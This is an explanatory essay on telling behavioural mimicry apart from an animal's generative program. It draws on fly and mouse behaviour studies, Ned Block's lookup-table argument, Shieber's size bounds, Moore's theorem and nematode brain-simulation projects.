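# Imitating an animal's behaviour versus having the program that generates it

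## What it means to reproduce an animal's behaviour

Computer models that act like animals or people vary greatly in what they reproduce. Some match a set of behaviours that their makers recorded or chose, which is behavioural mimicry. A more ambitious model would also reproduce the animal's generative program, which is whatever in the animal determines what it does next, including in circumstances nobody recorded.

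In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a video of a simulated fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust collects on it, and eats. A living fly also courts, fights rivals, learns, flees from a looming shadow, and copes with a room it has never seen, in a way that depends on how hungry it is. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists internal state and learning among the things the simulation largely lacks. A viewer could not have told this from the video, because a fly with the full program and a fly with only those three routines would look much the same while walking, grooming and feeding.

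### Describing what an animal does

An organism's behavioural repertoire is everything it can do and the conditions under which it does each thing. Two flies that both groom have different repertoires if one does it when dusty and the other when it smells vinegar.

Biologists traditionally describe behaviour with an ethogram, a catalogue of acts. Observers note each behaviour, describe it, interpret it and sort it into a category, then repeat the process. *Behavioural repertoires in moving crowds*, which uses the method to describe people in a holding area, calls the result a structured list of all observed behaviours. An ethogram therefore includes only behaviour that observers have seen.

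Software can now draw up a list of an animal's behaviours from video. Berman, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the stereotyped behaviour of freely moving fruit flies*, filmed 110 flies for an hour each at 100 frames a second. They reduced each image to 50 numbers describing posture, measured how strongly each number oscillated at 25 frequencies, and placed every moment on a flat map where similar movements lie close together. The flies' paths across the map paused in some places and moved quickly through others. The map divided into 122 regions, and the film showed that a pause in any one of them corresponded to a recognisable act, such as running or wing grooming. The flies spent roughly half their time in these repeatable acts.

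MoSeq (Motion Sequencing) divides three-dimensional video of mice into "syllables" of about a third of a second and records which syllables tend to follow which. Datta (2019), in *Q&A*, reports that about 40 syllables cover 95% of what a mouse does in half an hour in a bare bucket. The software finds more syllables when it has more video, so it gives no fixed number for how many a mouse has.

Datta's laboratory also exposed mice to the smell of a fox. The mice froze and kept away from the source, but MoSeq detected only their usual syllables, in new sequences. Mice with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, could still perform the syllables but showed no fear behaviour in response to the smell. A list of the syllables each mouse can perform would therefore barely distinguish a healthy mouse from one with this damage.

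The behaviour a study records also depends on where the animals are filmed. Berman and colleagues used a low dome in which flies could not fly, jump or climb the walls. *A framework for studying behavioral evolution by reconstructing ancestral repertoires* covers the "full repertoire" of 561 flies from six species, meaning whatever each fly did in an hour alone in a chamber that prevented jumping and flight, and where the researchers did not expect feeding or social behaviour. *Capturing continuous, long timescale behavioral changes in Drosophila melanogaster postural data* covers a much longer period, following male flies from two days after they emerged as adults until they died 4 to 8 days later. Its recordings span nearly the whole of adult life, but they include no flight or mating because each fly was kept alone under a ceiling 1.5 millimetres high.

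### The rule behind the acts

One can write a generative program as a rule that gives the probability of each possible action:

P(aₜ | hₜ, sₜ, xₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at time t, hₜ is the history of inputs and actions up to then, sₜ is the internal state (hunger, arousal, memory) and xₜ is the present input. History affects the action through the traces it leaves in the animal, so a complete description of sₜ would make hₜ redundant. Separating them is still useful because a camera can record much of the history but very little of the state.

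Flies show why the rule must include the animal's internal state. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* (Devineni and Scaplen, 2022) reviews many cases in which the same input produces different responses. Fed flies reject the taste of acetic acid, while hungry flies are attracted to it. After repeated puffs of air, flies walk more for about ten minutes, and they remain easy to startle even after their walking looks normal again. The most telling case involves P1 neurons, which drive courtship and aggression in males. Weakly stimulating these neurons in a solitary male may not visibly change his behaviour, but if another male is introduced after the stimulation has stopped, the stimulated fly is more aggressive than he would otherwise have been.

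*Exploring a strongly non-Markovian animal behavior* (2020) reports that a walking fly's current behaviour still carries information about what it did thousands of behavioural changes earlier. A model based only on the last few behaviours would miss this.

Now suppose someone records an animal for T moments. The recording is

D = (x₁, a₁), (x₂, a₂), …, (x_T, a_T), with each aₜ drawn from P(· | hₜ, sₜ, xₜ)

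Each moment gives one draw from the rule at one point, with sₜ hidden. Let Q be another rule that agrees with P at every point the animal visited and can be anything elsewhere. The recording is as probable under Q as under P, so no score computed from D can show which rule is right. More footage from the same arena mostly adds draws in the same small region. For example, the 40 million frames that Berman and colleagues collected all show a lone fly on the floor of a nearly featureless dish.

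In practice, fitting such a rule requires an assumption about how it extends between the observed histories, because no history repeats exactly. *Sex-specific behavioral feedback modulates sensorimotor processing and drives flexible social behavior*, for example, models how a courting male fly chooses between two kinds of song and silence. The model's inputs are ten measurements of the male's and female's movements and relative positions over the previous four seconds. It also infers a hidden state, with a separate mapping from inputs to song for each state. This model has the form of the rule above, for one choice in one kind of encounter.

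How much of the past must a model keep? *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) sets out an exact answer from computational mechanics, a branch of the theory of prediction. Put two histories h and h′ in the same class when

P(future | h, u) = P(future | h′, u) for every sequence of future inputs u

Each class is a "causal state", and the set of classes is the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full past does. Pasts in the same class must lead to the same future under every possible input, including inputs that never came up. For example, a stimulated male and an unstimulated one may have the same future as long as each stays alone, so a model fitted to films of solitary flies may not learn to distinguish them. But their futures differ if a rival appears, and the animal's program keeps the two states distinct even while the males are alone.

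### Where the word "generative" comes from

This use of "generate" comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined a generative grammar as a system of explicit rules that assigns a structure to each sentence of a language. A finite set of rules covers infinitely many sentences, most of which no one has ever spoken, so Chomsky rejected the idea of a language as an inventory of items. An ethogram, which lists an animal's behaviours, is an inventory of this kind.

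Chomsky also separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the actual use of it. Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so it gives only indirect evidence of that knowledge. The parallel with animals is limited because a generative grammar, as Chomsky warned, is not a model of someone speaking or listening. It describes what the speaker knows, but not how the speaker produces a sentence at a given moment. A generative program in the sense used here has to produce the behaviour, including slips and hesitations, so it is closer to what Chomsky called a theory of performance, with competence as one component.

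Researchers have since applied this distinction to comparisons of people and machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites the psychologist Chaz Firestone's warning that a task score may misrepresent the underlying competence if testers give the task to humans and machines in different ways. The score can overstate a system's competence, or understate it because the test is awkward.

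Statisticians use "generative" more loosely, for any model that can produce new data of the kind it was fitted to. MoSeq is generative in this sense because it can produce a synthetic film of a mouse. Datta says that a deep neural network would almost certainly predict a mouse's behaviour better, and that MoSeq sacrifices some predictive accuracy so that people can interpret its parts. Being able to produce such a film or predict behaviour does not show what the model's mouse would do outside the bucket.

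### Four claims of rising strength

When someone says that a model reproduces an animal's behaviour, they may mean any of four things:

1. Replay: the model reproduces recorded episodes.
2. One-step prediction: given the animal's real past, the model forecasts its next act.
3. Free-running generation: left to run alone, so that each act depends on its own earlier acts, the model goes on behaving as the animal does.
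4. Novel situations and intervention: the model behaves as the animal would in situations unlike those used to build it, in kind and not only in detail, and it changes as the animal changes when someone alters a part or an input.

Replaying an animal's recorded behaviour exactly is very weak evidence that a model has the program that generates it, since a video recording does the same. A living fly put back at the same spot in the same condition would probably do something a little different, so a good copy has to match the range of things the animal might do and how often it would do each.

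Predicting an animal's behaviour one step ahead can be very easy. In the films by Berman and colleagues, a single repeatable act lasted anywhere from 5 frames to nearly 2,500. The rule "in the next frame the fly will do what it is doing now" would be right most of the time during such acts, but a fly that followed only this rule would never switch from one act to another. A one-step predictor is also given the animal's real past at every step, which keeps its errors from building up. When a model runs freely, its small errors feed into its own later inputs, and it can drift into states the animal never enters.

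*Modeling Fly Social Behavior with Agent-Centric Pose Forecasting* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, that was first trained to predict the next video frame of flies moving in a group. It then ran on its own output for 512 frames, with what every simulated fly would sense recalculated at each frame. This tests free-running generation, because the simulated males can approach, chase and avoid others only through that loop. The test is limited, however, because the runs begin from stretches of the training data and the females follow the recorded tracks of real flies, so they cannot react to a simulated male chasing them.

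Machine learning researchers usually test a model on data held out from fitting. This guards against a model that has memorised its examples, but held-out film from the same dish doesn't test the model in a new situation. For a model built on those films, a new situation would be the presence of a rival or room to fly. Testing the effects of an intervention is more demanding still. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum removes a mouse's response to fox odour, so a model of the mouse should lose the response after the corresponding damage. Nobody can run this test on a model in which nothing corresponds to the striatum.

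### Simulation, emulation and upload

A model of an animal is an emulation, rather than a simulation, if its parts correspond to the animal's. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) takes these terms from computing, where a simulation mimics a system's outward results and an emulation mimics the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of detail.

A programmer could imitate a Nintendo 64 game by writing new software that looks and plays like its first level. An emulator instead recreates how the console's processor, memory and graphics hardware work, then runs the original game. An accurate emulator will also run games its author never tried, and it does not need to recreate the electric currents inside the chips. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes the same point with the Commodore 64, a home computer whose emulators reproduce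 its instruction set and timing. Nobody yet knows what the equivalent level of detail is for a brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom also put the difference into notation. Let the original have a state x that changes by a rule f under input I and gives an output through g, and let the model have counterparts in capitals:

original: x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), output g(x(t))
model: X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)), output G(X(t))

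The model simulates the original if it gives the same output, within a tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the original if it also uses the same rule to update its state, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so even an excellent emulation would drift from its original. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that the emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

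*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes imitating behaviour from having the program that generates it, using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain.

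Calling a model an emulation doesn't mean it is accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues rightly treat faithfulness as a separate measurement, since a model can have the right kind of parts but the wrong synaptic strengths, and behave nothing like the animal. The definition of a simulation also allows it to give the right output for every input, as the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine with a stored answer for everything shows. But an accurate emulation gives us a reason to expect the right behaviour where nobody has tested it, while a simulation's match with the recordings does not by itself.

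"Upload" is a stronger term than either word. Saying that someone has uploaded a fly means that a particular fly now exists in the computer, with whatever it had learned. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, therefore asks whether the supposed upload has an individual's memories or synaptic strengths. Without them, it says, the result is a generic model.

### A species or one individual

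The same question arises for claims well short of uploading. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between species-generic and individual emulations. A species-generic emulation would show the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, while the activity of an individual emulation would resemble that of one particular brain more than any other. They suggest that someone who knew an animal should be able to recognise it in its individual emulation.

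Even flies differ enough from one another for this to matter. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (2022) reviews work in which all the flies shared the same basic movements but differed considerably in how they organised them over time and in how smells altered that organisation. *Statistical mechanics of spontaneous behavior* (2026) identifies one such trait in 47 flies, each recorded for between 1.3 and 7.8 days. The typical length of a fly's pauses was stable enough to identify the fly, with a correlation of 0.85 across flies between the averages from the first and second halves of the recording. How often a fly paused fluctuated much more. A model fitted to pooled data from all 47 flies might reproduce the average pause length very well without matching any individual fly.

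A model can also resemble one individual without having the abilities of the species. The writer's friends might recognise the writer in the diary model at once, yet the model could still lack most of the abilities that any person has.

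## Ned Block's machine that answers from a stored table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that looks up its answers in a stored table. It would pass even a test that tried every possible input, including situations that footage of an animal may not cover. Block argued that the machine would still have no intelligence at all, meaning no thought or reason.

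Block was attacking behaviourism, which holds that having a mind is a matter of what someone does or would do. His machine also gives anyone testing a model a practical reason to worry that the model may just have stored the right answers. How serious this worry is depends mostly on how large the store would have to be.

### The test Block grants his opponent

In the test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block begins by improving this test so that his objection does not depend on its incidental faults.

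One fault of the Turing test is that it relies on a human judge, who may be too easily fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. Someone who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" might get a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Other judges might make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical. Block therefore removes the judge and supposes that somebody has found an objective definition of a "sensible" reply. He doubts that anyone could, and calls this supposition an enormous concession to behaviourism.

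A machine might also pass by luck, so the improved test covers replies to what the questioner typed and to anything else the questioner might have typed. A paralysed person, or a clever one pretending to be stupid, can think without giving sensible replies, so Block asks only for the capacity to give them. He calls this the neo-Turing Test conception, which defines intelligence as the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks.

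### How the machine picks a reply

English has a finite number of words, so a typist could type only a finite, though enormous, number of different strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines programmers who go through all these strings and keep the ones that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers imagine a specific person with a specific history, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, answering silly questions for a nephew.

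The machine holds this list and does nothing except search it. When the questioner types sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. The list covers everything the questioner could type next, so the search always finds a string, and every string stays sensible to the end.

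Block also describes a more compact version, in which the programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each possible remark after that, and so on. This produces a tree that stores each shared opening only once.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), traces the idea to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, which Block turned into a full argument. Shannon and McCarthy observed that a machine that stored an arbitrarily chosen response to every possible stimulus would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but wouldn't fit the usual idea of it.

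### Why Block says the machine does not think

The machine is intelligent on the neo-Turing conception, since it can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. Block thinks a machine built by people would deserve the credit for its own answers if it had general methods for learning and solving problems, just as a child taught well by its parents does.

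Block compares the table to a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so his brilliant play is no evidence of his own skill. Block adds that the table is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because its answers are borrowed. He argues that a table that came into existence by cosmic accident would be no more intelligent.

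So two systems could match in everything they do and would do, even though only one of them thinks. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. His argument excludes only one kind of process, so thinkers need not work as people do. If Martians were good company and wrote good films, nobody should call them unintelligent just because their brains process sentences differently.

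Block's example doesn't depend on typing either. Suppose a creature's eye sends pictures made of black and white dots to its brain. The number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle list every sequence and store a movement for each, producing a robot that acts sensibly in every situation. The number of sequences grows very quickly, though. An eye with a grid of only 10 by 10 dots can send 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, or about 10³⁰, and ten pictures in a row allow about 10³⁰¹ sequences.

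One objection is that the table has no answers once the hour-long test ends. Block replies that programmers could build a table for a test of any chosen length, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years either. An opponent might answer, drawing on Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, that a person's language mechanisms could go on forever if they had unlimited memory and nothing interfered. Block agrees, but this answer appeals to mechanisms inside the person, which a behaviourist has no right to do.

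Unlike ordinary behavioural mimicry, Block's machine gives a good answer to every possible remark for a full hour. If the programmers had used a correct theory of Aunt Bertha, the machine would say exactly what she might say, even in conversations nobody had ever held. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, it would be an excellent simulation of her but not an emulation. A model can therefore act correctly in new situations without using the right kind of process, at least if we allow tables of unlimited size.

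### How large the table would be

Take a conversation in which the questioner types just 100 words, from a vocabulary of 20,000. The number of possible strings is

20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If we replaced each atom with a whole universe of atoms, and did this four times, we would have 10⁴⁰⁰ atoms, still far too few for each string to have its own.

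The table would still be too large to build if it left out the gibberish, which makes up most of these strings, and kept only plausible English. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, which Shieber takes to be five bits per word. At that rate, a 100-word text has 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, likely versions. For an hour of conversation, Block considers an estimate of 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which would give 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

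The philosopher Daniel Dennett challenged Block on this at a conference in 1978. He was willing to define intelligence as the ability to give sensible replies, provided the system avoids exponential growth in size. A table cannot, because each additional word multiplies the number of entries. In 1985 Dennett called Turing's test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking".

Shieber worked out the objection in detail. He accepts that it is logically possible for a table to pass, but argues that passing a real test is still overwhelming evidence that the machine is not using one.

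His argument starts from a dartboard with a red patch of unknown size. If 75 of 100 darts thrown at random land on red, the patch almost certainly covers more than half the board. In the same way, a judge can draw k sequences of remarks at random from all the possible ones and see how often the machine replies sensibly. If it can handle no more than half of all possible sequences, then

probability of succeeding on over three-quarters of the sample < e^(−k/16)

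For 100 sequences this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that does well on the sample can therefore handle more than half of everything the judge might have said, including remarks the judge never made. To do the same, a table would need more than half of its 10⁴³⁰ entries, which is still far too many to store.

Next, Shieber estimates how much a table could possibly hold. He imagines a bit of information in every cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across, throughout a volume larger than the part of the universe that could ever have affected us. That gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A table of that size could cover all sequences of about

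log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 664 bits

At five bits per word, this is about 133 words, or less than a minute of speech. This counts only the judge's words, because the tree needs just one reply to each remark. A conversation with equal turns would take about twice as long. The length depends very little on the estimate of the universe's capacity. A lower estimate of 10⁹⁰ bits reduces it to 60 words. If Shieber's figure were too small by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the judge would need about 800 words.

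### Does the size argument answer Block?

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. Behaviourists offered the neo-Turing conception as an account of what "intelligence" means, and such a definition fails if something could satisfy it without being intelligent, even if the laws of physics rule that thing out. He adds that physics might not rule it out, since a region of infinitely divisible matter could store a table of any size in a space as small as a head. Shieber answers that physicists now accept a limit on how much information a region can contain, and that this limit applies however finely the region's matter divides.

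Block also argues that Dennett's amendment concedes psychologism's claim that one must impose a condition on what happens inside a system. Requiring the system to avoid an exponential explosion is such a condition. This condition is also ambiguous. If the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some cut-down version of the table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail, because human thinking may also rely on methods that would break down on a long enough task.

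Block is right about the concept of intelligence, as Shieber concedes. But someone who has just seen a real system pass a long, unrehearsed test wants to know what is likely to be going on inside it, and Shieber is right about that. The system can't be a complete table, so it must have some more compact way of producing answers that it did not store.

Shieber's calculation relies on random sampling, however, and no judge can choose evenly from all possible conversations. Judges ask what occurs to them, and a builder can predict much of this. Block suggests that a hybrid machine, with a fairly small set of stored trees and some tricks like Weizenbaum's, might do as well as most people, who misread sentences, get bored and ramble. Shieber's calculation does not rule out such a hybrid. A judge has a better chance of exposing one by following up its answers, and Shieber notes that choosing questions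 based on earlier replies can reduce the error much faster than random sampling.

We also learn little from a program's size if the program can get outside help. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, just as Jones did with the grandmasters' moves. The size limit has to apply to everything the machine can draw on during the test.

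A compact process need not be intelligent. Shieber claims only to have removed Block's counterexample, and leaves room for others. Block himself proposes one, a computer that predicts your next move by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so the storage it needs does not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block thinks it would mimic a philosopher without doing philosophy, and he extends the doubt to a computer that simulates your neurons. He admits that his case here is incomplete, and according to Shieber he said in 2002 that the claim went too far.

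### Moore's theorem about machines in closed boxes

Edward Moore proved a more general result about finite-state machines in 1956. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states, an output for each state, and a rule that gives the next state from the present state and the input. The tester can choose the inputs and watch the outputs but cannot look inside.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses a box with two buttons and a light to illustrate the difficulty. Someone presses the buttons for an hour in all sorts of orders. The light is always on after button 1 is pressed and always off after button 0 is pressed. The obvious guess is that the box is a machine with two states, "on" and "off".

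But suppose the tester pressed a button once a second for an hour, or 3,600 times. A different machine could give the same responses while counting the presses, then keep the light off from press 3,601 onwards. It would need about 7,200 states, because it has to store the count as well as whether the light is on. Another hour of pressing would reveal the difference, but would not detect a similar machine that counts to 7,200.

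Moore proved that for any machine and any experiment on it, other machines exist that would have given the same results but would differ from it in some further experiment, as Chris Fields (2012) states in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*. This remains true even if the tester has several identical copies of the machine. Fields explains that a finite experiment can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. Scientists can still build and test models, but they cannot infer from the observations alone that a model is complete.

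A recording of an animal leaves the same gap, and Moore's theorem extends it to experiments in which the tester chooses every input.

The gap closes if the tester knows a limit on the number of states. Suppose the tester has a complete description of one machine, with m states, and wants to know whether an unknown machine always behaves the same way. The following conditions have to hold:

- both machines are deterministic, so the same presses from the same start always give the same outputs;
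- both have the same buttons and the same possible outputs;
- the unknown machine has at most n states;
- the tester can return it to its starting state before each sequence, and sees the output at the start and after every press.

If the machines then agree on every sequence of m + n − 2 presses, they agree on every sequence of any length.

To see why, pool the states of both machines, at most m + n in total, and group them by output. If there is only one group, the output never changes and the machines are trivially alike. Otherwise, split any group whose states one press would send to different groups, and repeat. Each round allows for one more press, and once a round splits nothing, no later round will. Starting from at least two groups, m + n states allow at most m + n − 2 splits.

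For the box with the light, m is 2. If the tester knows that the unknown machine has at most three states, then n is 3 and sequences of three presses are enough. There are only eight of them, from 000 to 111. Here is a three-state rival, which starts in state P:

| State | Light | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | off | P | Q |
| Q | on | P | R |
| R | on | P | P |

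This rival matches the two-state box on every sequence of one or two presses. On 111, both lights go on at the first press and stay on at the second, but the third press turns off only the rival's light. Two presses are therefore not enough to tell the machines apart, so the bound cannot be lower in this case.

The number of sequences grows quickly as the limit on states rises. A rival with 22 states can behave perfectly except that it shows the wrong light once if the first 20 presses match a secret combination. Any of the 2²⁰ combinations, slightly over a million, might be the secret one, so a tester who cannot look inside has to try them all. At one press a second, that takes about eight months.

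The method is hopeless for an ordinary computer program because a memory of b bits can be in 2ᵇ states, so a memory of just 40 bytes has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. Shieber's argument therefore doesn't follow from Moore's bound and establishes something weaker. Random tests can show that a machine gives good answers to most inputs, and the limit on its size shows that it did not store all those answers. The machine could still go wrong on a rare input, since it needs very little memory to respond differently to one particular sequence. Animals are also harder to test because they are not deterministic, so a tester has to repeat each sequence many times and compare how often each response occurs.

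### Small models and unforeseen inputs

The size argument also applies to models of animals, provided the test covers enough different situations. MoSeq divides a mouse's movements into roughly 40 syllables, which allow 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, different sequences of ten. A half-hour film contains only about 5,400 syllables, so a table of what the mouse did after each sequence of ten would have at most 5,400 entries. It would have no entry for a sequence that was not in the film. If a model no larger than this table repeatedly predicted the next syllable correctly after such new sequences, it must have captured some regularity in the behaviour.

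But a mouse in a bare bucket may repeat itself so much that the table contains a match most of the time. In that case, even a very small model's success is weak evidence that it has the program that generates the behaviour. The strength of the evidence depends on the model's size compared with the number of different answers the test could require.

The builder also must not know what the tester will ask. Any real table has gaps, and a builder who knows the questions can store answers to all of them beforehand. Shieber compares this to a "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics the program handles well. The transcript looks just like one from an honest test, so someone who didn't choose the questions learns very little from reading it. A video of a simulated animal has the same weakness if its makers chose the scene.

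Builders can also hide gaps through their choice of what to imitate. Block considers the objection that a table made last year could not discuss this year's news. He answers that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe, who has heard nothing for twenty-five years and so would not be expected to know the news. Similarly, a modeller who claims only to reproduce a lone fly in an empty dish has an excuse for leaving out courtship and flight. A tester can fairly accept that excuse as long as nobody later calls the model a copy of the whole fly.

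Moore's theorem applies only while the box stays closed. A tester who can open it may find the counter or the secret combination without pressing a million sequences of buttons.

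## The nematode worm: a full wiring diagram and no full model of behaviour

Biologists have examined the mechanism behind behaviour more fully in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, or *C. elegans*, than in any other animal. It is a roundworm about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has only 302 neurons. Every worm has the same neurons, as *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) explains, so laboratories can pool what they learn about each one. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of these neurons and the synapses between them, the first connectome of any animal.

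Computing power is not the obstacle to simulating a worm. Max Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. If a wiring diagram were enough to give us an animal's generative program, somebody should have had the worm's program decades ago, but forty years after White's map, nobody has a model that does everything a worm does.

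### What a worm does

A worm crawls forwards, reverses, turns and pauses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how it combines these movements into longer-lasting states, such as "roaming" (fast, with few turns) and "dwelling" (slow, with many). When its food disappears, it searches nearby with sharp turns, then ranges more widely. It follows gradients of salt and temperature. It learns to approach smells that came with food and to avoid smells that came with harm. It sleeps while it moults and becomes still after stress or a large meal. Males, which have about 80 extra neurons, leave food to look for mates.

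Crawling is the easiest of these to imitate. A worm's posture is a curve, which one can describe by the body's angle θ at each point s from head to tail. Greg Stephens and colleagues found in 2008 that four basic curves, which they called "eigenworms", account for about 95% of the variation in the shapes of crawling worms. The posture at time t is roughly

θ(s, t) ≈ a₁(t)e₁(s) + a₂(t)e₂(s) + a₃(t)e₃(s) + a₄(t)e₄(s)

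where each e is one of the basic curves and each a says how much of it to add. Two of the curves are waves a quarter of a cycle apart, so raising and lowering a₁ and a₂ in turn sends a bend along the body. A few lines of code can do this without any neurons. Lifelike wriggling is therefore a weak test of a worm model. A better one is whether the model reverses, turns and searches when a worm would.

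### From OpenWorm to the models of 2026

On 1 January 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a resolution to "simulate the whole C.Elegans brain" (Asterisk, *We can, must and will simulate nematode brains*). The open-source project OpenWorm followed in 2011. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour "emerges from its underlying physiological processes".

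OpenWorm's roadmap of February 2026 shows that its simulation is still far from complete. The simulation has 302 neurons with identical electrical properties, which the builders borrowed from recordings of muscle. The neurons drive 95 muscles in a soft body made of about 100,000 particles, but the body sends no signals back to the neurons, so the simulated worm cannot feel a touch or detect food. The roadmap reports that the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of a real worm's. However, the standard run lasts 15 milliseconds, and a crawling worm takes about two seconds per cycle of bending. The roadmap also lists the software for checking movement against real worms as broken. OpenWorm planned to have 128 distinct classes of neuron by September 2026, and responses to touch and chemical gradients by December.

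Zhao and colleagues did connect the senses in 2024, in a model called BAAIWorm. Zanichelli and colleagues describe it as a detailed simulation of 136 neurons, with 14 types of ion channel, in a body with 96 muscles. As the body moves, what it senses changes, and the neurons respond. The simulated worm's only behaviour is zigzagging towards an attractive chemical, which it does much as a real worm does. Removing the synapses from the model spoils its forward movement, so the wiring contributes to that movement.

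Much of BAAIWorm also comes from fitting rather than measurement. Its builders checked five neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the others from neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until activity across the network resembled recordings from real worms.

The same circuit can produce behaviour that no worm has. *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026) uses BAAIWorm's 136 neurons, with their synapses unchanged, in the controller of a robot that handles objects. One trained network converts camera images into currents for the 15 sensory neurons, and another converts the voltages of the 80 motor neurons into robot movements. The second network also receives information from the images that has not passed through the worm circuit. If the robot performs well, the trained networks may be responsible for much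 of that performance. The same applies to *The digital sphinx*, which uses worm wiring to make a simulated fly walk.

*Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (Kim, Florman and colleagues, 2025) describes modWorm, the broadest of the recent models. It combines 279 neurons, muscles, a body, and feedback from the body to the neurons. The simulated worm crawls forwards and backwards, turns, and backs away when the researchers stimulate the right neurons. The model leaves out the 20 neurons of the pharynx, the pump a worm uses to feed.

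Kim and colleagues did not fit the basic version to any behaviour, which makes its successes more informative than BAAIWorm's. In one test they pushed a wave of force along the simulated body, and the resulting postures differed from a real worm's by about 20%. They then calculated the neural activity that would correspond to that force and let the simulated nervous system move the body instead. The error fell to 4.6% for forward movement and 3.6% for backward movement, within the variation among real worms. It fell this far only when the wave had a period of about two seconds, close to a worm's natural rhythm. Kim and colleagues also tested the model by intervention, though only on movement. By deleting neurons from the model, they reproduced the results of experiments in which biologists had destroyed touch-related neurons in living worms.

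Other models each cover one part of the worm's behaviour in more detail. Hironaka and Sumi (2025), in *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis*, simulate how a worm returns to the salt concentration in which it grew up. *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion* (2025) is about forward crawling, and *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) is about the neurons that switch a worm between crawling forwards and backwards. Researchers can't simply combine these models, because a single neuron may take part in several behaviours.

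In *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics*, Cohen and Dunkel (2026) write that there was still no complete model of how neural activity leads to behaviour. They start from recordings of moving worms rather than from the wiring, and link the activity of 12 neurons to four states: forward, reverse, and turns towards the back or the belly. In their model the worm switches between states at random, at rates estimated from the recordings. This can give a realistic mixture of crawling and turning, but the rates do not depend on whether the worm is hungry or has just lost its food. The model can also be used to calculate which neurons to activate to steer a worm along a chosen path, and experimenters could test these predictions by activating those neurons.

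### What the wiring diagram leaves out

White and his colleagues pieced their map together from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male, so it does not describe any one worm. Biologists have since mapped about ten more worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections can differ between hermaphrodites of the same age, even though mostly the same neurons touch each other.

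A complete map of one worm would still not show how strong each synapse is, or even whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. For example, the neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY by releasing glutamate, but it excites AIY instead because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like molecule that acts as a signal.

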